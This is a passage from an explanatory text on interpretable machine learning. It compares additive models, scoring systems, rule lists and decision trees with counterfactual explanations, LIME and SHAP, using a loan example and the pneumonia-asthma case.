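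Statisticians often fit the curves with splines, which are smooth curves joined from simple pieces. Caruana and colleagues instead use boosting, in which a program adds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the remaining error. Each tree uses only one feature, so the trees for a feature add up to a single curve. The program then looks for pairs of features that explain the error still left. It repeats the fitting on random resamples of the data, and the variation between the results gives error bars for each curve. On their data, splines captured the same broad trends but missed detail.

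To read one prediction, a reader finds the patient's value on each graph, adds the heights to the model's baseline and converts the total into a probability. In a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, the baseline risk is about 10%, or log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else contributed 0, an 86-year-old with such a fever would have a total of at least about −0.85, or a 30% risk of death.

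A reader can also learn facts about whole groups of people from the curves. Suppose the bank's income curve followed the old formula up to £50,000 and was flat from there on. Income could then add at most 2.5 to anyone's score, so the bank would refuse every applicant with more than £15,000 of debt, however much they earned. A reader could work this out from the graph, but an applicant given a counterfactual with a lower debt wouldn't learn from it that no income would have been enough.

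### The asthma problem

The pneumonia model is the best-known case of people finding a flaw by reading a model. In the 1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

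The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to know what other patterns needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it.

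Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project hadn't noticed the last two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. Experts can delete or redraw a suspicious graph. Every graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall.

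Single explanations could have missed this. A counterfactual would reveal the problem if it showed that a low-risk patient would have been high-risk without her asthma. But the program returns that counterfactual only if removing asthma is the smallest change that flips the prediction for one of the patients somebody happens to check, and for many patients a change in age or temperature may be smaller. A program restricted to things that patients can change would never alter a history of asthma. Someone who already suspects asthma can test a black box by switching that feature on and off for many patients. This doesn't help with patterns that nobody has thought of, and the researchers gave up on the networks because of such patterns.

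Someone who knows no medicine could read the whole model and see nothing odd in the asthma graph. Whether the pattern is a flaw also depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to predict who will die given the care that patients usually get, and the asthma pattern is correct for that purpose.

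A reader can't explain every pattern in the graphs from the model alone. The risk from age is flat up to 50, rises after that, and jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity and health insurance, and that the second might be an artefact or come from doctors treating the very old differently. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the data had no rates between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and entered 0, as they did for 91% of patients. The graphs also change if researchers add or remove a correlated feature and refit the model, so they can't be read as the causal effects of age or heart rate.

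The model also becomes harder to read as it grows. A second model from the same paper, which predicts hospital readmission within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Instead of going through all the graphs, the researchers show the six terms that raise one patient's risk the most. For a patient with a 93% predicted probability of readmission, four of the six are counts of past hospital stays, including 19 in the last year. This list is much like an attribution, except that its numbers are the actual terms in the model's sum. But another problem like the asthma one could easily be missed in a graph that nobody opens.

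### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights, so that people can add up the points by hand. Sociologists and doctors made such systems long before machine learning. Rudin traces them to at least a 1928 model for predicting parole violations, which assigned points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Because the model lists these points, anyone who reads it can see what is wrong with it.

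The loan formula converts exactly to points. Dividing every weight by 0.05 gives one point for each £1,000 of income and minus two for each £1,000 of debt, and approval requires 20 points. The refused applicant has 30 − 16 = 14 points, which is 6 too few. She can see from the points that paying off £1,000 of debt would raise her score as much as earning £2,000 more.

Most fitted formulas don't have such convenient weights. The obvious solution is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights, but Rudin reports that this tends to give inaccurate models. Rounding treats each weight separately, so many small errors can add up, and a feature with a weight of 0.4 disappears entirely. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that she developed with Berk Ustun, searches directly for the best whole numbers:

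minimise (average logistic loss) + λ × (number of non-zero weights), with every weight a whole number from −10 to 10

The logistic loss is the penalty that ordinary logistic regression minimises, and λ sets how much each additional feature adds to the total penalty. Ten features allow 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible sets of weights, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them. For a moderate number of features, it can find the best or nearly the best set within minutes. A doctor who worked with Rudin's group had spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, removing and rounding features by hand. One of the models the algorithm produced predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release, using five terms that are each worth plus or minus one point.

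### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree classifies an input by checking a series of conditions. At the root, it might check whether an applicant's debt is above £5,000, and the result determines which condition comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. A reader can follow this path to see which conditions led to the decision. To find counterfactuals, she can follow the paths to leaves with the other decision and note which conditions the applicant doesn't meet.

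Trees need many leaves for relationships that a formula expresses in one line. The loan boundary is a diagonal, and a tree that compares one feature at a time with a cut-off can only approximate it in steps. With one step for every £1,000 of debt up to £20,000, the tree would need 20 income cut-offs and 40 leaves. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) reports experiments in which one standard program produced a tree for recognising letters with 2,429 paths, the longest of which ran through 46 levels. A person can still follow any one path but could not keep the whole tree in mind.

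Some of this size comes from the way programs build trees. The classic algorithms, CART and C4.5, are greedy. They add one condition at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that moment, and later remove those that turn out not to help, but they don't reconsider earlier choices in light of later ones. Rudin writes that such methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. Small changes in the training data can also produce a completely different tree. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the tree they find most sensible from many that are equally accurate. It's less reassuring for an applicant, since the reasons for her refusal may depend on which tree the bank chose.

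The alternative to greedy methods is to define the best model and search for it. Rudin gives this objective for trees, rule lists and similar models:

minimise (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

Size can be the number of leaves in a tree or the number of rules in a list. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule adds as much to the score as misclassifying another 1% of the training data, so a rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules with an error of 33% scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A list of five rules with an error of 32% scores 0.32 + 0.05 = 0.37, so the shorter list is better by this measure despite its higher error.

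*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem for rule lists with an algorithm called CORELS. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule whose condition is true decides the case. Any rule list can be rewritten as a tree, and any tree as a rule list. CORELS builds lists from the top and calculates a lower limit on the score of every list that starts with the rules chosen so far. The limit is the share of the data those rules already misclassify plus λ times the number of rules. It holds because adding rules further down can't undo those mistakes. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best complete list so far scores 0.36. If two opening rules already misclassify 35% of the data, every list that starts with them scores at least 0.37, so CORELS can discard all of those lists at once.

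The penalty also limits the search in other ways. Always predicting the more common outcome requires no rules and is wrong at most half the time, so with λ at 0.01 the best list can't have more than 50 rules. Each rule in it must also decide at least 1% of the cases. CORELS generally finds the best list in seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no better one exists. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions supplied in advance, so different age bands could lead to a better list.

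For people in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has 2–3 prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. For a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply but the second does, so the list predicts arrest. If she had no more than one prior offence, none of the first three rules would apply and the list would predict no arrest. It would also predict no arrest if she had the same three offences but were 24 or older, or 20 or younger. Changing only her sex would make no difference, and neither would a fourth offence, because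 the third rule would then predict arrest. Anyone can work out the effect of every change to a single feature by hand in a minute.

The reader also sees that, for a woman with three prior offences, the model predicts no arrest at 20, arrest at 22 and no arrest again at 24. It's hard to believe that the real risk changes this way. Perhaps the data included too few young women with several prior offences for another rule to improve accuracy enough to outweigh its penalty. A counterfactual such as "at 24, you would have been classified as low-risk" sounds reasonable and doesn't reveal the problem. Angelino and colleagues themselves warn that CORELS models are not suitable for making policy, because they are not causal and don't account for the different consequences of the two kinds of mistake.

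Rules, like the other kinds of model, are readable only if their features are. A judge can understand "more than three prior offences". If the third rule were instead "stability index above 0.7", and the index came from another company's software, the list would be just as short, but the judge would not know what that rule meant. Even a feature with a familiar name can have unexpected values, such as the heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia data.

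### Redundant conditions and short reasons

The path through even a small decision tree can be a misleading explanation of the tree's prediction. Izza and colleagues show this with a textbook dataset about whether the weather is suitable for tennis. Their tree checks humidity first and, on humid days, then checks the outlook. The path for a humid, overcast day therefore includes both conditions, but the outlook alone determines the prediction, because the tree predicts tennis on every overcast day, humid or not.

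Redundant conditions are common in decision trees. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that, with two tree-building programs, an average of 32.1% and 46.9% of the paths contained at least one. In published trees from methods that minimise size, including one that Rudin helped develop, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One path tested five features although two were enough. Better optimisation can't always solve this. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when at least one of *m* boxes is ticked. Any tree that gets every case right has to check the boxes one by one, so one of its paths contains *m* conditions, although the last one, a ticked box, is sufficient.

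Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations, which seems too strong given their other results. The path always leads to the tree's actual prediction, and their program removes the redundant conditions in a fraction of a second per tree on average. The finding does show that a person who wants the shortest valid reason may need software even for a model she can read. Such a reason is technically a post-hoc explanation, but it is provably true of the tree.

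Counterfactuals are easier to get from a tree. For each leaf with a different prediction, a program notes which features would have to change for the input to reach it, and drops any set that contains a smaller one. There is at most one set per leaf, so listing them all is quick. For the 22-year-old woman, the complete list has two entries, her age and her number of prior offences. The path to each leaf also shows which new values would work.

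A large model can have short reasons as well, which is Rudin's reply to the worry that readable models must be tiny. She describes a set of rules for refusing credit, in which any one rule is enough for a refusal:

- the credit history is too short and at least one past account went bad;
- at least four past accounts went bad;
- at least one payment problem is recent and a high percentage of accounts have had problems.

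Even if the set contained hundreds of such rules, the bank would have to show a refused client only one that applies to her. That rule is a complete reason for the refusal, whatever else is in her file. This reply depends on Rudin's assumption that the bank has to justify only refusals, because explaining an approval would mean showing that none of the hundreds of rules applies. Falling rule lists make a similar trade-off in medicine by putting the patients at highest risk first, so the most urgent predictions need few conditions and the less urgent ones need more.

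The short reason is also not a counterfactual. A client with a recent payment problem and a high percentage of problem accounts may also have four bad accounts. If the bank shows her only the third rule and she waits until the payment problem is no longer recent, the second rule still applies and the bank refuses her again. To find out what would get her the credit, she needs to know every rule that applies to her now and check that the change doesn't bring her under a new one.

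## How do counterfactuals differ from LIME and SHAP?

A bank that can't or won't give applicants a readable model can still send each of them a few numbers showing how much each feature mattered. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known ways to calculate these numbers. Like many counterfactual searches, they need only the model's outputs. But LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual search can rank different features as most important in the same refusal, even when all three are working correctly.

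### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model may be too complicated to follow as a whole and still be nearly linear close to one input. Their program has four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input.
2. It runs the black box on each copy and records the output.
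3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
4. It fits a linear model with few features to the weighted results and shows the user the coefficients.

The fitted model g is the one that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the original input and z is an altered copy. L adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs, and πₓ weights each one by how close z is to x. D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Ω penalises complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features.

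For the refused applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000, the program might try an income of £32,000 with a debt of £7,000, which scores −0.1, and an income of £27,000 with a debt of £10,000, which scores −0.65. It would find that each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.05 to the score and each extra £1,000 of debt subtracts 0.10. These are the bank's own weights, because the bank's formula is linear. If the bank returned only decisions, not scores, the result would depend on how far the copies were from the applicant. If they were all very close, the bank would refuse every one, so both coefficients would be 0.

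LIME makes the copies by deleting words from text or greying out patches of images. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that the accuracy figure didn't reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

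### How SHAP works

SHAP is short for Shapley Additive Explanations. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a team earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and divide up the difference between one person's score and the average score, which they call the base value. The attribution for feature i is

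φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the average score the model gives when the features in S have this person's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants. The formula is equivalent to revealing the person's features one at a time, noting how much each changes the average score, and averaging each feature's changes over every possible order.

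Two features can be added in only two orders. Before anything is known about the applicant, her expected score is the average, 0.4. It is −0.1 given only her income, 0.2 given only her debt, and −0.3 given both.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.4 to −0.1: −0.5 | −0.1 to −0.3: −0.2 |
| Debt first | 0.2 to −0.3: −0.5 | 0.4 to 0.2: −0.2 |

The order makes no difference here because the formula is linear and v treats the two features as independent. Each attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the average, for example 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5. When features interact, different orders give different effects, and the average can hide how much they vary. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, passing a million at 20 features, so software usually works from a sample of them.

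Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers and the base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

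The theorem determines how to divide v but not how to define it. Suppose the bank also records the age of each applicant's phone but doesn't use it in its formula. People with old phones tend to earn less. If v averages only over people who share the known values, an old phone lowers the expected score and gets a negative attribution. If v averages over all applicants, the phone gets an attribution of 0. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the first way but offer the second as an approximation, which is now widely used.

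They also show that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values used by SHAP if LIME switches each feature between "present" and "absent" and replaces its closeness weights with a particular set of weights. For the loan, with "absent" meaning average, it would return −0.5 and −0.2.

### Three correct answers about one loan

| Method | Result for the refused applicant | What it describes |
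|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.05 per £1,000 of income, −0.10 per £1,000 of debt | How the score changes near her |
| SHAP | Income −0.5, debt −0.2 | Why she scores less than the average applicant |
| Nearest counterfactual | A debt of £5,000 | A small change that reverses the decision |

SHAP ranks income first, while the nearest counterfactual changes only debt. The applicant's income is one typical spread below average and her debt is only a third of a spread above average, so income accounts for most of the gap between her score and the average applicant's. But changing debt by one typical spread moves the score by 0.6, compared with 0.5 for income, so a smaller change is enough to reach the decision boundary if it is made to debt.

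Neither the LIME nor the SHAP result includes the threshold. If the bank approved everyone who scored −0.3 or more, the applicant would have her loan, but all four numbers would be the same. She could combine LIME's slopes with her score and the threshold to work out that she needs £3,000 less debt, but with a more complicated model this calculation could fail outside LIME's neighbourhood. The counterfactual also leaves out information. If the bank used the score to set interest rates too, "a debt of £5,000" wouldn't tell her how much she would gain by paying off £1,000. Wachter and colleagues call the two approaches "generally incomparable" for this reason.

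### Large attributions that don't affect the decision

With more complicated models, the feature with the largest attribution may be one that makes no difference to the decision at all. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, all switched on. The system says yes if the score is at least 1, and the score is

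A + B + 10AC + 10BC

With all three features on, the score is 22. SHAP ranks C as the most important, giving it 10 points and A and B 6 each, but switching C off leaves a score of 2, and the decision is still yes. C adds to the score only when A or B is on, and either of those is enough for a yes on its own.

An obvious repair is to apply SHAP to the decision, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the score. C then gets 0, as it should. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that this creates another problem, because quite different rules now get identical attributions:

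| Score (yes if at least 1) | Attributions of A, B, C | What reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + 10AC + 10BC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Switching off A and B together |
| AB | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Switching off A or B |
| A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Switching off A, B or C |

In the last rule, changing C alone can reverse the decision, but C's SHAP value is 0 because adding C raises the result in some orders and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel.

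They found similar behaviour in real data. They used 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club to simulate a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for each of four refused loans. It gave two of these loans the same top features, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other fifteen, with only one in common. For one applicant, they let only the loan amount and the income vary. SHAP gave each a value of 0.5, and changing either was enough for approval. When they lowered the lender's risk limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to change both, but the SHAP values stayed at 0.5.

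Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't blame SHAP for this, since its designers meant it to explain predictions, not decisions. Their counterfactuals also differ from Wachter's. Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a set of words to delete, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend that definition by resetting features to fixed values, usually the average. Under this definition, the refused applicant has exactly one explanation, her income. An average income would bring her score to 0.2, but an average debt would only bring it to −0.1. So this kind of counterfactual gives the same answer as SHAP about the loan, and a different answer from the nearest counterfactual. Part of the difference between attributions and counterfactuals therefore comes from what each compares the person with.

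### Compared with what?

To measure how much an applicant's salary mattered to a loan decision, a program has to replace it with another salary, because nobody can evaluate the application without one. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, raise the question of which salary to use, and the answer is unclear. Images have the same problem. Grey pixels seem to have no effect if the comparison is a plain grey picture, while only fine texture seems to matter if it is a blurred copy of the original.

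Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much an explanation can depend on the reference values used. One refused Lending Club applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, so the size of the loan was one explanation of the refusal. They then replaced the averages with values predicted from approved applicants who were otherwise similar. The loan was only $123 above its predicted value, but the applicant's income was $32,568 below, and income became the only explanation. They suggest that averages may suit an investor deciding whether to fund a loan, while an applicant needs to know how she differs from similar people who got one.

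One can also use a counterfactual as SHAP's baseline. For the refused applicant, with a baseline income of 30 and debt of 5, SHAP assigns 0 to income and −0.3 to debt. With a baseline income of 36 and debt of 8, it assigns −0.3 to income and 0 to debt. In each case, the values add up to the distance from the threshold, so they describe the refusal rather than her difference from the average. They add little when the counterfactual changes only one feature, but when it changes several, they show how much each change contributes.

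Other hybrids use SHAP to generate counterfactuals. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values to find which features work for and against a classification, then uses this information to build counterfactuals. Ranking features this way can make the search much faster when the data has thousands of them.

### Using counterfactuals to test attributions

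Counterfactuals can also test whether the features at the top of an attribution matter to the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* does this with two measures. A feature's necessity is how often a program can find counterfactuals by changing that feature alone. Its sufficiency is how much harder it becomes to find them when that feature is held fixed. For the refused applicant, income and debt are both fully necessary, since changing either one alone can get her the loan. Neither is sufficient, since she can still get the loan by changing the other.

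The researchers took the top three features according to LIME and SHAP for 200 people from each of three datasets. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing only the features outside the top three produced a counterfactual almost every time. Sufficiency was close to 0 on German-Credit and on Adult-Income, a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. The results differed on the Lending Club dataset, which has one dominant feature, the loan grade that the company assigns. Changing LIME's top feature there was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but that feature's sufficiency was still below 20%.

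These results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they sound. On German-Credit, the experiment compares one feature with 17 others that can all change together, so it's unsurprising that the 17 can have more effect. In a model with 20 features, few could be sufficient on their own. The rankings were also mostly in the right order, with higher-ranked features more necessary than lower-ranked ones. But the experiment does rule out reading "most important" as "change this and the decision changes".

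The same researchers turned counterfactuals into attributions by counting how often each feature changes across a varied set of them. On German-Credit, the two features that ranked highest by this count in 98% of cases ranked only 13th and 18th with LIME. On a hospital dataset with over 200 features, where the model predicts who will be admitted, the count favoured the information recorded at triage, LIME favoured the patient's main complaint, and SHAP favoured demographic features. An analyst who used only one of these methods could form a very different idea of the model depending on which one they chose.

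*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) proposes a general framework in which necessity and sufficiency can have logical, probabilistic or causal versions. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) connects them to SHAP, reporting that each term in the Shapley sum measures how sufficient a feature is when added to a particular set of other features. This fits the hospital results, since counterfactuals show what would change an outcome, while SHAP shows what pushes towards it.

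### How large is a neighbourhood?

LIME's coefficients describe the model near one person, but someone has to choose what counts as near. Wachter and colleagues show this with a curve that depends on a single variable. They fit straight lines to it around the same point, and the lines slope up, slope down or are flat depending on the width of the range used. Suppose a person wants a score of −10 or less. One line predicts that she will get it at a value of −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Another gives a value near 0.9, which is a peak of the curve. The counterfactual correctly gives a value of 2.15.

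Wachter et al. argue that a local model has to trade off accuracy, ease of understanding, and the size of the area it covers. They compare relying on one to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, and for a very long one the driver should ignore the compass and find the motorway. They knew of no work on explaining these limits to laypeople.

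Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter later put the objection more mildly. They compare local models to Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely because they know where it breaks down. A developer who knows a local model's limits can use it to try out many changes and even derive counterfactuals, so it offers her more than a single counterfactual would. A loan applicant, however, doesn't know those limits. Some relationships also don't fit a linear model of any size. For example, no single weight for wings can describe how we tell bees, flies and spiders apart. An animal with six legs and four wings may be a bee. With three wings it is probably a bee that lost one, and with two it may be a fly. You would only call it a spider if it had eight legs and no wings.

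Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that a model may be so strongly curved near an input that no linear explanation is faithful, and suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing users the result. This would warn users of a bad fit, but a good fit in one neighbourhood doesn't show that the fit will be good in another. LIME also generates its copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made it fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

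### Disagreement between methods

Many data scientists run several attribution methods and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

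Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about COMPAS, the re-arrest risk tool, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90) when both used the same image patches. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

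Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the loan example, SHAP puts income first while LIME gives debt a steeper slope, and both are right. But users who don't know what either number means can still be misled, and most of the interviewees read both as rankings of importance. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers a more practical response, which is to train the model so that the explainers agree, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. This presumably pushes the model towards simpler behaviour, but two explainers can agree on something misleading.

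Counterfactual methods also give different results from one another. On the German-Credit dataset, attributions derived from Wachter's method were less similar to those derived from DiCE than to those from LIME or SHAP. Unlike conflicting attributions, though, two different counterfactuals don't contradict each other. Either a lower debt or a higher income can get the applicant her loan.

### Deceiving LIME and SHAP

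A dishonest provider can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations because both methods query the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real person. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people but make unbiased predictions on the artificial inputs. The explanations then look harmless, and an applicant who receives one has no way to notice the discrimination.

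Researchers are still working on defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). But a defence against one trick may not stop another, and a provider who controls both the model and the explanation has many tricks available. Counterfactuals can be manipulated too, as researchers have trained models whose counterfactuals change when the input changes slightly. The deception matters less to a developer who uses LIME to debug her own model, because she has no reason to rig it.

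### Flaws in exact Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that SHAP can mislead even when its values are exact, whereas the problems described so far might come from poor approximations or careless reading. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of features that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of 0, and that both can happen in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

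Suppose a bank approves only people with a steady job and no unpaid bills. Half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have unpaid bills, so the bank approves a quarter of them. One applicant has a steady job and unpaid bills. Her bills alone guarantee refusal, so her job is irrelevant in this sense. SHAP still assigns +0.125 to her job and −0.375 to her bills. These add up to −0.25, the difference between her outcome (0) and the overall approval rate (0.25).

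A defender of SHAP can reply that the two measures capture different things. Knowing that someone has a job raises her chance of approval when nothing is known about her bills, and once she pays the bills, she gets the loan only because she has the job. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the mismatch can be extreme. In some functions, a feature that is crucial to the prediction gets 0, while a feature that plays no part in any explanation and can't be used to construct an adversarial example gets the largest value. The defender's reply works for the job example but seems weak for a case like that, because few people will expect the feature with the largest value to do nothing.

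The critics have since tried to repair SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws entirely to the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed replacements based on whether the prediction stays the same, rather than on average scores. In one of them, a set of features has a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the bills then score 1 and the job scores 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires that a feature score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

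This repair brings SHAP closer to counterfactuals. To prove that a set of features guarantees a prediction, a program must show that no counterfactual changes only the other features. For neural networks, this is computationally hard in the worst case, as is finding the nearest counterfactual, so the repaired version will probably be slow on the models that most need explaining.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

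In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution alone is enough to tell how the model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a line from a baseline to the input.

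For such methods, and for any class of models flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In a test of whether the model reacts to a feature, sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the guaranteed probability of reporting no reaction when there is none. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

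The proof keeps the model the same near the person and changes it far away. Suppose the bank leaves its formula alone for incomes up to £50,000 but greatly lowers the scores of people who earn more, perhaps because it suspects them of lying, and this reduces the average score from 0.4 to −0.1. The refused applicant still scores −0.3, and her counterfactuals are unchanged, so £6,000 more income would still get her the loan. But the attribution for her income is now 0 instead of −0.5, and it would become positive if the bank lowered the high earners' scores further.

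People do read attributions in the way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so attributions might do better on real models. To test this, the researchers trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction of change raised the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the input, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

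The theorem has limits. All these methods are correct for linear models, so SHAP works for the loan formula. The gradient is reliable for very small changes. Anyone who can query the model can also test its behavior directly. In one calculation for ten features, with a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first decide what they want to know and then choose a method that tests it directly. A counterfactual search does this for one question, whether some nearby change reverses the decision.

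Work from late 2026 examines when attributions can be trusted. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, find that model simplicity is crucial for both SHAP and counterfactuals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that whoever provides an explanation should state what the recipient may conclude from it. Their card for SHAP in medical diagnosis includes how stable the attributions are and whether they are connected to the prediction. The provider can show that connection only if the features don't interact strongly. For many of the models that people find hardest to understand, an honest provider would therefore have to warn the doctor not to rely on the attributions.

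## What does a counterfactual reveal about the rest of the model?

Suppose a second bank uses the same loan formula with one extra rule: it refuses anyone who earns £37,000 or more and owes £7,000 or more. The refused applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000, gets the same counterfactuals from both banks. Each would approve her if she earned £36,000 or if she owed £5,000. The debt cut is the nearest counterfactual at both banks because the extra rule only turns approvals into refusals, so it can't create a closer approval.

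But the banks disagree about someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 8. The first bank's formula gives a score of 0.2, so it approves. The second bank refuses, because it lends to a person who owes 8 only if she earns at least 36 and less than 37. If the applicant aims for 36 and finds a job that pays 38, the second bank refuses her again. The bank's explanation was true, but she couldn't tell from it which kind of bank she was dealing with.

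Ordinary models can behave like this too. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on Californian census data to predict income. For one person they plot, increasing the working hours beyond the counterfactual's value brought back the unfavourable prediction.

### When is an explanation informative?

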